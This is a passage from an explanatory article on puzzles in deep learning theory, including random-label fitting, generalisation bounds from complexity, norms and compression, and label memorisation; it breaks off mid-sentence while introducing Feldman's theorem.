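# Unexplained behaviour in deep learning as a starting point for theory: memorisation, double descent, pruning, forgetting and neural tangent kernels

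## What counts as a puzzle in deep learning, and what would explain it?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable values that a computer tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. Current systems for language, images and speech use it. Engineers found most of its methods by trial and error, and trained networks behave in several ways that older theories of learning gave no reason to expect. For instance, a network can fit examples with randomly assigned labels, yet the same kind of network does well on new data when the labels are real. Some researchers start from observations like this one and look for a principle that explains them. Others derive the behaviour of networks from the equations of training and then check the result against experiment. How far the first approach can get compared with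 the second depends on technical details, which require a few basic concepts to understand.

### Fitting a curve to ten points

Suppose someone measures a quantity $y$ at ten values of $x$ between 0 and 1. The true relation is $y = \sin(2\pi x)$, but each measurement carries a small random error (noise), and the experimenter has only the ten points. The task is to predict $y$ at values of $x$ that nobody has measured. One possible model is a polynomial,

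$$f(x; w) = w_0 + w_1 x + w_2 x^2 + \dots + w_M x^M .$$

The coefficients $w$ are the model's parameters. The experimenter fixes the order $M$ beforehand.

A loss function measures how badly the model fits. Here it can be the average squared error, $L(w) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_i (f(x_i; w) - y_i)^2$, and training is the search for parameters that make it small. For a polynomial there is an exact formula for the best coefficients. Neural networks have no such formula, so engineers use gradient descent: start from some initial values, compute the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), take a small step the opposite way, and repeat. For a single coefficient the step is

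$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \eta \cdot \tfrac{2}{10}\sum_i \big(f(x_i; w) - y_i\big)\, x_i^{\,j},$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the step size. Each coefficient moves in proportion to the current errors, weighted by how strongly it affects the prediction at each point.

A neural network replaces the polynomial with a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of numbers (the weights) and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero. The parameters, written $\theta$, are the entries of all the matrices and a few additive constants. The width of a network is the number of units in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers.

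The loss on the ten points is the training error. A model's usefulness depends on its expected error on new points from the same source, which statisticians call the risk. Computing the risk exactly requires knowing the source, so practitioners estimate it with the test error, the average error on examples they kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the training error, $R(h) - \hat R(h)$, where $h$ is the trained model, $R$ its risk and $\hat R$ its training error. A model generalises well in the everyday sense when its test error is low. A small gap doesn't guarantee this, because the training error may also be high.

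With $M = 1$ the model is a straight line and cannot follow the sine curve. With $M = 3$ it follows the curve fairly closely. With $M = 9$ it has ten coefficients for ten points, so it can interpolate the data, passing through every point exactly, including the noise. Training error drops to zero, but the curve swings widely between the points, and the test error is far higher than with $M = 3$. In a standard version of this exercise, the largest coefficients exceed a million because huge positive and negative terms have to cancel at the ten data points.

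The usual remedy is regularisation, which means any change to training that favours simpler solutions. Even a very weak penalty on the squared size of the coefficients brings the largest coefficient below a hundred and makes the ninth-order curve look like a sine wave again.

A polynomial of order 20 would be overparameterised, meaning that it has more parameters than it needs to fit the data exactly. Infinitely many settings of its coefficients give a curve that passes through all ten points with zero loss. Something other than the loss, such as the starting values, the training procedure or an added penalty, therefore determines which curve training produces. Image networks of the 2010s were also overparameterised. *Science of Deep Learning*, a university lecture (Khodak, 2025), compares two of them on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training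 images. A network with 1.7 million parameters classified 93.57% of test images correctly, and one with 36.5 million reached 96.2%. Both can fit their training images perfectly. Judging by the ninth-order polynomial, one would have expected the larger network to do very badly on the test images.

### The trade-off between bias and variance

The theory behind that expectation comes from imagining the experiment many times over, each time with ten fresh noisy points. Each repetition gives a slightly different fitted curve. The bias at a given $x$ is the distance between the average of these curves and the truth, and the variance is how much the individual curves scatter around their average. For squared error the expected test error splits exactly into three parts:

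$$\text{expected test error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Straight lines fitted to different noisy samples from the same curve have high bias and low variance, because they all miss the curve in much the same way. Ninth-order polynomials are roughly right on average, but any single one may be far off. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat applied this analysis to neural networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992) and concluded that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". If so, test error should fall and then rise as a model grows, and practitioners should choose the size at which it is lowest.

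The bias-variance decomposition is algebra, but the trade-off is an additional claim about how bias and variance behave. The algebra allows both to fall together. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, reviewed the evidence and found the trade-off well supported for several methods, including nearest-neighbour prediction and decision trees. In ordinary linear regression with fewer parameters than data points, variance grows in proportion to the number of parameters. But when Neal measured bias and variance directly in neural networks on several image datasets, both could fall as the networks got wider. Textbooks had presented the U-shaped curve as true of all models, though it holds only for some, and part of the surprise at large networks came from that generalisation.

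### Open equations

Deep learning is an odd subject for a science to be puzzled by, because people wrote all its rules. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients: an architecture $f(x;\theta)$, a dataset, a loss $\mathcal L(\theta)$, and a learning rule with random starting values, in the simplest case

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal L\big(\theta^{(t)}\big).$$

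An experimenter can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value at every training step. The equations that govern training are also known from the start, whereas a neuroscientist has to infer a system's laws from partial measurements. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is the complexity of deep learning, not a lack of access to its workings. Millions or billions of parameters interact nonlinearly, and the outcome depends in subtle ways on settings such as the learning rate.

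The data are a partial exception. Anyone can inspect each training example, but nobody has a compact mathematical description of the distribution that photographs or sentences come from, and any theory of test error needs such a description as an input.

Knowing a network's equations also makes it harder to say what would count as an explanation. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that the update rule already explains everything in one sense, because one can calculate each activation, gradient and later state of the network from the parameters and the data. But this amounts to running the experiment again. Someone could follow every step of gradient descent on the ninth-order polynomial, see the curve begin to swing, and still not know that it swings because ten free coefficients are enough to fit ten noisy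 points exactly. Unlike the step-by-step calculation, that explanation also applies to other datasets and models.

### Phenomena, and two directions for theory

Jeffares and van der Schaar take their definition of "phenomenon" from *Identifying and Understanding Deep Learning Phenomena*, a workshop at the 2019 machine-learning conference ICML. They quote the workshop as seeking "interesting and unusual behavior observed in deep nets" that researchers can isolate and study by itself. On its page, the workshop asks for studies that describe such behaviour quantitatively and then replicate or falsify it. Taken together, these descriptions make a phenomenon, or puzzle, a repeatable observation about trained networks that conflicts with what theory or intuition predicted.

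The last part of that definition makes a puzzle depend on someone's expectations, and people's expectations differed. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that several of the famous puzzles were never mysterious. Its simplest example is a polynomial of order 150 with the penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, where $\gamma > 1$, so coefficients on higher powers of $x$ are penalised more heavily. When the data come from a simple curve, the fit relies on the low-order terms and predicts well, but the same model can also use its high-order terms to fit pure noise exactly. Since such a simple model can both fit noise perfectly and generalise on structured data, there is good reason to doubt that this behaviour is special to neural networks. The example doesn't show what plays the role of the penalty in a network, where no such penalty has been explicitly added.

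Simon and colleagues distinguish top-down from bottom-up theory. In top-down theory, researchers start from an empirical observation and look for the principle that explains it. In bottom-up theory, they start from the mathematics of the network and its training and derive consequences that experiments can check. Physicists have done a great deal of top-down theory, and Simon and colleagues list Kepler's laws among their examples. Kepler found from astronomical records that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun, but he had no correct explanation for it. Newton derived the rule from his law of gravitation about seventy years later.

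These are the puzzles that have drawn the most theory, or that matter most in practice:

- Many theorists expected that a network which generalises well must be unable to fit arbitrary labels, but standard image networks fitted randomly labelled training sets almost perfectly.
- Intuition treats memorisation, the dependence of a trained model on individual training examples, as the opposite of learning, yet networks that perform well on new data also memorise some of their old data.
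- The bias-variance trade-off implies that test error keeps rising once a model has passed its best size, but in double descent it peaks near the size at which exact fitting first becomes possible and then falls again.
- If a network keeps its accuracy after pruning has removed most of its weights, one would expect to be able to train the small network from the start, and this usually gives worse results except for particular sparse subnetworks known as lottery tickets.
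- A person who learns a second skill mostly keeps the first, whereas a network trained on a second task can abruptly lose the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.
- Test accuracy normally rises along with training accuracy, but in grokking, first seen on small algorithmic datasets, it rises only long after training accuracy has reached its maximum.
- Classical optimisation theory implies that gradient descent misbehaves where the sharpness of the loss (the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives) exceeds $2/\eta$, yet at the so-called edge of stability sharpness hovers around that value while the loss goes on falling over the long run.

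The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a different sort of object, since nobody observed it and wondered at it. It came out of a calculation. The polynomial shows the idea in miniature. Its output is linear in its coefficients, so the gradient of the output with respect to them is always the list $(1, x, x^2, \dots, x^M)$, whatever values they have. Take the inner product of these lists at two inputs and the result is

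$$K(x, x') = \sum_{j=0}^{M} (x x')^j .$$

In one step of gradient descent, an error at the training point $x_i$ changes the prediction at $x$ in proportion to the kernel $K(x, x_i)$, so the kernel governs the whole of training. For a neural network, the corresponding kernel normally changes as the parameters change. In 2018 Jacot and colleagues derived an infinite-width limit in which the kernel stays fixed, so the network trains like a linear model and its behaviour can be calculated.

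This makes the NTK the natural comparison for the puzzles. It is almost purely bottom-up theory, and it can be tested on observations that weren't used to derive it. Simon and colleagues note that linearised models of this kind reproduce double descent. They also note the limitation that, at infinite width, the network's internal features barely change during training, while those of real networks change a good deal.

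### Three tests for an explanation

An explanation devised to fit a known result should first be tested on whether it predicts results outside the setting it was made for. Jeffares and van der Schaar show why with a deliberately absurd theory. They rounded the parameters of networks from published examples of double descent and grokking, counted the prime numbers among them, and showed that the count tracked test performance in both. This fit gives no reason to expect the same in another network. Khodak gives a more serious example from the edge of stability. Sharpness hovers near $2/\eta$ in convolutional image networks, so one can predict that it will do the same in Mamba, an architecture built for sequences, and test this. If the prediction holds, it extends the regularity to a new setting. Explaining why the value is $2/\eta$ requires more, such as predicting how the parameters move once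 sharpness reaches that value.

The second test is whether the explanation could have failed. The 1992 study of bias and variance shows how easy it is to shield a claim from this test. Geman and his co-authors held that variance increases with the number of hidden units. When their own measurements showed it dipping in the largest networks, they attributed the dip to "convergence issues" and perhaps to having stopped training early. That guess was reasonable at the time and could have been checked, but because of it the claim stood for decades despite contrary data. The claim that training prefers simple functions has the same weakness unless its proponents define simplicity before looking at the results, because any function that training finds can be described as simple in some respect.

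The third test is whether the explanation holds in current large models. Most of the puzzles come from small networks, often trained on CIFAR-10 or artificial tasks. According to Jeffares and van der Schaar, double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and attempts to produce standard grokking in realistic settings had failed by the time they wrote. Wilson adds that large language models are often not overparameterised. An explanation that assumes the network fits every training example exactly would not apply to the main training of those models, though it may still apply when someone fine-tunes them on a small dataset.

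An explanation that fails the third test can still be true. Studying an artificial case can also expose an error in a general belief, as double descent did for the U-shaped curve. Jeffares and van der Schaar think this is the main reason to study such cases.

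## What did networks that fit random labels show about theories of generalisation?

Fitting random labels is an artificial task with no practical use, but it tested the belief that a model does well on new data when it belongs to a class of functions too limited to fit arbitrary data. Statisticians had built a large body of theory on that idea, and until 2016 many theorists of deep learning were trying to extend it to neural networks.

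### Bounds based on the richness of a model class

The error of a fixed function on $n$ independent examples is usually within about $1/\sqrt n$ of its risk, for the same reason that a poll of a few thousand people comes close to the national figure. This reasoning doesn't cover the training error of a trained network, because the network was selected from a whole class of functions to fit those same examples and may fit them by luck. Theorists guard against this with a uniform convergence bound, which guarantees that training error and risk are close for every function in the class $\mathcal H$ at once. The guarantee holds whichever function training produces, but it gets weaker as the class gets richer.

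Theorists usually measured richness by VC dimension or by Rademacher complexity. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. For example, a straight line across a plane can separate three points in all eight ways, provided they are not in a row, but no set of four points allows this, so the VC dimension is 3. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit coin flips. Draw $\sigma_i = +1$ or $-1$ at random for each input $x_i$, find the function that matches the draws best, and average over many repetitions:

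$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H) = \mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\tfrac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i)\Big].$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set, every $h$ in the class then satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + 2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

If the class can fit any labelling of the training inputs, then every sequence of coin flips has some function in the class that matches it, so $\mathfrak R_n = 1$ and the right-hand side is greater than 1. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but gives no information. The VC bound, whose last term grows like $\sqrt{v \log n / n}$ for a class of VC dimension $v$, also becomes vacuous once $v$ reaches $n$.

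Theorists already knew that the class of all functions a large network can compute was too rich for such bounds, but many hoped that ordinary training reaches only a small, simple part of it. The blog post *the paper that killed deep learning theory* describes a sense of "cautious optimism" in early 2016. Some theorists were measuring simplicity by the size of the weights. Others had shown that removing one training example hardly changes the result of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, if training is short.

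### The randomisation experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the training labels in two image datasets with random ones and trained standard image networks on the result with unchanged settings. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers also switched the usual explicit regularisers on and off: data augmentation (random crops and similar changes to the images), weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) and dropout (randomly switching off units during training).

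| Network and data | Labels | Explicit regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | crops, weight decay | 100.0% | 89.05% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | none | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | none | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18% | 77.84% |
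| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | none | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | dropout, weight decay | 91.18% | 0.09% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | none | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The small Inception network, with 1.65 million parameters, learned all 50,000 random labels, taking only a small constant factor longer than it took to learn the true ones. The networks also reached zero training error when the researchers shuffled the pixels of each image separately or replaced the images with Gaussian noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. They had evidently learned the pattern in the true labels while also fitting the random ones.

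Zhang and colleagues also proved that this capacity requires few weights. A two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights, $c(x)=\sum_j w_j \max(a\cdot x - b_j, 0)$, can produce any outputs on $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions. They choose a direction $a$ along which the points have $n$ different positions, and place one threshold $b_j$ just below each position. The unit with the lowest threshold is then active on every point, the next on every point but the lowest, and so on. They set $w_1$ to give the right output at the lowest point, then $w_2$ to give the right output at the next. Setting $w_2$ doesn't change the output at the lowest point, because the second unit is inactive there. Continuing in this way fits all $n$ outputs.

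Suppose a theorem gives an upper bound on the generalisation gap that holds for every source of data and depends only on the architecture, the training procedure and $n$. The bound is then the same for true and random labels. With random labels on CIFAR-10 the gap was about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be about 0.9 or higher, which makes it useless for the same network trained on true labels, whose gap was 14 points. This rules out VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity of the whole class as explanations of the smaller gap. It also rules out uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained model, because its definition does not depend on the labels. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, write that training performance alone may reveal "nothing at all" about test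 performance.

The experiment did not refute any theorem, since a vacuous bound is still true. Regularisation still mattered, as removing it lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 18 points. Bounds that depend on the labels or the trained weights also remained possible, because they can take different values for real and random labels. A network that can fit noise may also fit real data in a different way.

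### Real patterns before noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested that last possibility in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They used "memorisation" to mean whatever networks do when trained on noise, and looked for the same behaviour on real data. In one experiment they trained a network 100 times, each time from a different starting point and for a single pass over MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network classified many digits correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. When they replaced the images with noise, how often the network was right varied between examples only about as much as chance would produce. Some real examples are therefore easy because they share patterns with others, which would make no difference to a procedure that stored each example separately.

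They then trained networks on a mix of real and random labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before a network had fitted most of its training set, and fell as it went on to fit the random labels. During that later stage, the network's decision boundaries also moved closer to the data, so tiny changes to the pixels altered the predicted class of many more images. Dropout could considerably slow the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones.

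These results describe an order of events without deriving it. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) makes this criticism and cites deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers, as a simplified case where theorists have derived the order. When trained with squared error, these networks first learn the directions in which inputs and labels are most strongly correlated. A pattern shared by many examples produces a strong correlation, whereas random labels produce many weak ones, so the network fits the noise late. Because deep linear networks can only compute linear functions, this is a plausible mechanism for image networks but doesn't prove that they learn the same way.

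### Bounds from norms and margins

Most theorists responded by letting the bound depend on the trained weights. The spectral norm of a weight matrix, $\|W_k\|_2$, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so the product of these norms over all layers limits how sharply the output can change with the input. The margin of an example is the score that the network gives to the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Multiplying the last layer by ten makes both quantities ten times larger without changing a single prediction, so what matters is the norm relative to the margin. Leaving out logarithmic factors, a typical bound is

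$$\text{test error} \le \hat R_\gamma + O\!\left(\frac{B\,\ell\sqrt{p}}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_{k=1}^{\ell}\|W_k\|_2 \cdot \text{dist}\right).$$

Here $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$, $B$ is the largest input length, $\ell$ is the number of layers, $p$ is their width, and dist measures how far the weights have moved from their starting values relative to their size. According to the follow-up blog post, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, networks trained on real labels tended to have smaller spectral norms and larger margins than those trained on random ones. Bounds of this form could therefore distinguish between the two kinds of network.

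Theorists had designed these bounds to be larger for networks trained on random labels than for networks trained on true ones, so meeting that condition is a weak test. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether the bounds also fall as fast as the test error when the training set grows. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, updating the weights after every example, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, but the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$. Even after division by $\sqrt n$, the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, ten times as much data would reduce the test error by a factor of 2.7 and increase the bounds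 by a factor of about 4.8 or more.

The bounds scaled better with $n$ when batches were larger, so the exponents are not universal. But the networks trained on batches of one example also generalised, and a theory of generalisation should explain why. Even the old bounds based on counting parameters fall as $n$ grows.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports a search that found no strong evidence that the problem was a local one with margins, in which the network's scores are unusually high right around the training points while its decision boundary is simple. Nagarajan and Kolter located the problem in uniform convergence itself.

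### A classifier that fails when the noise is reversed

They proved their point with a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part $x_1 = 2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. It also has a noise part $x_2$ with $D$ coordinates, each drawn from a Gaussian with variance $32/D$, where $D$ is much larger than $n$. Starting from zero weights, one step of gradient descent gives

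$$w_1 = 2nu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, x_{2,i}.$$

The first part points along the true signal, and the second is a sum of the noise in the training examples. Multiply the classifier's output by the true label, so that a positive score means a correct answer. The signal always contributes $2nu\cdot 2u = 4$. Taking $D = 1000n$ for illustration, the noise contributes as follows:

- On a training point, the point's own noise is part of $w_2$ and contributes its squared length, about 32. The score is about 36, which is correct.
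- On a new point, the noise is unrelated to $w_2$ and contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The score is about $4 \pm 1$, which is wrong less than once in 10,000 times.
- On a training point whose noise someone has reversed, from $x_2$ to $-x_2$, the contribution is about $-32$. The score is about $-28$, which is wrong.

The classifier therefore has almost no test error, yet it misclassifies every point in the reversed training set $S'$. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small fraction of datasets, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because Gaussian noise is symmetric and $S'$ is exactly as likely as the training set $S$. If the bound excludes at most a quarter of all datasets, then for at least half of them it must cover both $S$ and $S'$. The classifier trained on $S$ has a risk near 0 and an error of 1 on $S'$, so the bound must be nearly 1. This holds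 even if the class contains only the classifiers that this procedure produces, all of which have tiny test error.

Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for the same failure in a trained neural network. The two classes lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units on $n$ points, with $n$ between about 4,000 and 65,000, and test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$. To make the bad dataset, they moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were about 60,000. Plots showed that this happened because the decision boundary bulged around a training point far enough to take in the nearest part of the other sphere. Around random new points, the boundary mostly ran between the spheres.

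Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale and complicated on a small one. The small-scale complications rarely affect a new point, but a uniform convergence bound has to allow for them. Nagarajan and Kolter proved or measured this in constructed examples. Nobody has shown that this is why bounds fail for networks trained on photographs.

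In those examples, the result rules out every bound that is two-sided, limiting the difference between risk and empirical error in both directions. This includes bounds tailored to the training procedure and bounds with a separate value for each trained network. A purely one-sided bound could avoid the problem, because it limits only how far the risk exceeds the empirical error, and on $S'$ the empirical error is the higher of the two. But Nagarajan and Kolter note that the usual techniques are hard to make one-sided, and according to the sequel post, later attempts have had little practical success. Their result also does not rule out bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation, or methods based on weaker forms of stability.

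### Wilson's reply: bounds from compressibility

Wilson argues that learning theory had a suitable tool all along. The countable-hypothesis bound dates from the 1980s and charges for how unlikely a function was, instead of for the size of the class. Before seeing the data, assign every possible function $h$ a probability $P(h)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac1\delta}{2n}} .$$

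The proof starts with one fixed function. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its risk exceeds its training error by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. We then choose $t$ separately for each function so that this bound equals $P(h)\,\delta$, and solving for $t$ gives the square root above. The probability that the gap exceeds this limit for any function is at most the sum of $P(h)\,\delta$ over all functions, which is at most $\delta$.

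*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that this becomes the textbook bound for finite classes if every function in a finite class gets the same probability. Wilson instead gives higher probability to functions with short descriptions. If the trained network fits in a file of $C$ bits, then $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most about $C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$. $P$ needn't be correct, since a poor choice only loosens the bound.

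With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term works out as follows:

| Stored function | Size | Added to training error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 million weights at 32 bits each | 6.6 megabytes | 19.1 |
| The largest file that gives any guarantee | about 18 kilobytes | 1.00 |
| A heavily compressed network | 1 kilobyte | 0.24 |
| Any function that fits 50,000 random labels | at least 20.8 kilobytes | at least 1.07 |

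So a network with 2% training error that fits into one kilobyte would have a test error of at most 26%, with 95% probability. The last row follows from counting. Each random choice among ten classes carries $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so a code fixed in advance will usually need at least about 166,000 bits to store all 50,000 labels. The bound is therefore vacuous for the network that learned random labels, as it should be, but may still be informative for the one that learned real labels.

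PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one function to a distribution $Q$ over functions. They replace $\ln(1/P(h))$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which measures how far $Q$ departs from the prior $P$. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, $Q$ can spread over all of them, which reduces the KL term. Wilson cites a 2022 PAC-Bayes bound that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability. He also reports non-vacuous bounds for language models with billions of parameters, some of which get tighter as the models grow.

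Wilson calls the underlying principle a soft inductive bias, which means allowing every function but preferring some to others. The polynomial of order 150 with a heavier penalty on its higher powers was one example. A hard restriction, such as a limit of order 2, works well on small datasets but fails when the true function is more complicated. In his experiments, a penalised polynomial of order 15 did at least as well as both the order-2 polynomial and the unpenalised one at every dataset size he tried.

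His claim that none of this is peculiar to neural networks is well supported. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical model, reproduces the experiment with partly random labels on CIFAR-10. It fits every label and does gradually worse on test images as the share of random labels rises. Linear regression can also fit noisy labels exactly with little harm to its predictions. Zhang and colleagues had already fitted MNIST exactly using a linear method without regularisation, and the test error was 1.2%. Preprocessing the images halved the error but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390, so a small norm alone doesn't explain good predictions even for a linear method.

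It is less clear that the bounds explain generalisation, because one can compute them only after training the network and measuring its compressed size. They replace the question of why networks generalise with the question of why training on photographs produces compressible functions. This is progress, because the theorem connects two things one can measure separately, compressibility and generalisation, and gives the right result for random labels. Wilson suggests that large networks have many more compressible solutions than incompressible ones, which makes the compressible ones easier to find. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low, and got networks that generalised about as well as ones trained by SGD. But he calls it "a fascinating open question" why larger models have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions.

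The certificates are also loose. The two CIFAR-10 networks in Khodak's comparison had test errors of about 6% and 4%, so a guarantee of 16.6% would not distinguish between them. Many of the best bounds also apply to a compressed version of the network. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, setting $w_2$ to zero gives a simple classifier with an excellent bound, but no two-sided bound can extend that guarantee to the original. They suspect that compression removes the same small-scale complications in real networks. Wilson answers that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the recent bounds for language models do not rely on this kind of compression. His answer makes the bounds more relevant in practice, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for the original network.

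### Bounds in 2026

Theorists have kept working on bounds for more specific settings, as in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which treats networks trained by gradient descent, and *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026). The most ambitious recent attempt to explain why larger networks do better comes from Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. They work bottom-up from the equations of a fully connected network, without assuming that it behaves linearly in its parameters. Simplified, their bound is

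$$\text{generalisation gap} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l}(d_l+d_{l-1})\,r_l}\,,$$

where $d_l$ is the width of layer $l$ and $r_l$ is roughly the number of directions that the training examples occupy to a meaningful extent when they enter that layer. A very wide layer adds little if its inputs vary in only a few directions. Li and Xu call the sum the Riemannian Dimension, and it is specific to the trained network.

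In their experiments, the sum usually fell as networks grew. On MNIST, widening the hidden layers from 64 to 4,096 units reduced it from 64 million to 48 million, while an estimate of the VC dimension rose from 0.9 billion to 21 billion. On CIFAR-10, going from 20 to 110 layers reduced it from 8.8 million to 2.6 million, and the measured gap shrank from 7.5 to 5.8 percentage points. The sum did not always track the gap, which on MNIST was about 2 points for both the narrowest and the widest network. The CIFAR-10 networks were also convolutional, so the theorem for fully connected networks does not cover them.

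These values are still too large to guarantee anything. Dividing the smallest, 2.6 million, by 50,000 training images gives 52, and its square root is about 7, but a useful bound has to be below 1. The version of the theorem that Li and Xu prove without extra conditions also depends on averages over the whole source of data, which nobody can compute from a training set. The measurements therefore use a version that assumes the training examples reveal all the important directions in which new examples will vary inside the network. Li and Xu leave it as an open problem to show when trained networks satisfy that condition.

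## Is memorising training data ever necessary, and how much do models store?

A network that fits 50,000 random labels must have memorised them, because nothing in the images predicts the labels. With real labels, a correct answer on a training image is much weaker evidence of memorisation, since the network may have generalised from other examples. Researchers have to tell memorisation from generalisation before they can ask whether memorisation helps or harms. They use three main methods, which can give different results for the same example.

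### Influence, reconstruction and membership

Leave-one-out influence compares training with an example to training without it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorisation of example $i$ by a training procedure $\mathcal A$ on a dataset $S$ as

$$\text{mem}(i)=P\big(h_S(x_i)=y_i\big)-P\big(h_{S\setminus i}(x_i)=y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the example's input and $y_i$ its label. Here $h_S$ is a model that $\mathcal A$ trains on all of $S$, $h_{S\setminus i}$ is one that it trains without example $i$, and the probabilities cover the randomness of training. Suppose a collection of bird photographs includes one penguin seen from behind. Ten networks trained on the full collection all label it "bird", but only two of ten trained without it do so. Its memorisation value is $1.0-0.2=0.8$. A typical robin that all twenty networks get right has a value of 0.

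Averaged over the training set, the first term is the training accuracy, and the second is roughly the accuracy on unseen examples. The average memorisation value therefore equals the generalisation gap in expectation, so a large gap means the network has memorised many labels. For example, a network with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy has an average value of about 0.24.

Reconstruction tests whether someone can get the model to output the example itself. For a language model, the usual method is to give it the first part of a training passage and check whether it continues the passage word for word. This needs no retraining, but Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, argue that a successful reconstruction does not prove memorisation. For example, a model that prints all 31 digits of $2^{100}$ may have calculated them.

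Membership inference is the task of telling whether an example was in the training set. A simple attack guesses "yes" whenever the model's loss on the example is below some cutoff. This can work even when reconstruction fails. In some of the models that Morris and colleagues trained, the attack scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although they could not extract a single training passage.

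Feldman's definition covers only memorising labels. A classifier can memorise that an unusual photograph is labelled "bird" without storing the photograph. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) treats memorisation of the data points themselves as a separate problem.

### The cost of ignoring rare examples

Feldman argues that accurate classifiers have to memorise labels because photographs and texts contain so many rare kinds of example. A class such as "bird" is a mixture of subpopulations, with many species in many poses and settings. A few of these are common but most are rare, so many appear only once in a training set. Feldman assumes that a learner cannot reliably label members of a rare subpopulation until it has seen one.

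Suppose a training set contains 10,000 photographs in ten classes. Of all photographs, 80% come from common subpopulations, 10% come from 1,000 rare subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and 10% are oddities unlike any other photograph. The training set then has about 1,000 oddities. Each rare subpopulation has a probability of $(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000})^{9{,}999}\approx 0.37$ of appearing exactly once, so about 370 of them contribute a single example. About 1,370 photographs therefore resemble nothing else in the set, and the learner can't distinguish the 370 that will resemble future photographs from the oddities.

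Fitting an oddity does not improve accuracy, but fitting the only example of a rare subpopulation raises accuracy on that subpopulation from 10%, the rate for guessing, to 100%. Each such example adds 0.009 percentage points to overall accuracy, so 370 of them add 3.3 points. A learner that fits no isolated photographs misses this gain. Fitting all of them captures it without lowering accuracy, even though 1,000 of the stored labels will never be useful.

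Feldman's theorem makes this general. Let $\alpha$ be the unknown frequency of a subpopulation, and let opt be the lowest expected error that any learner could achieve. Then

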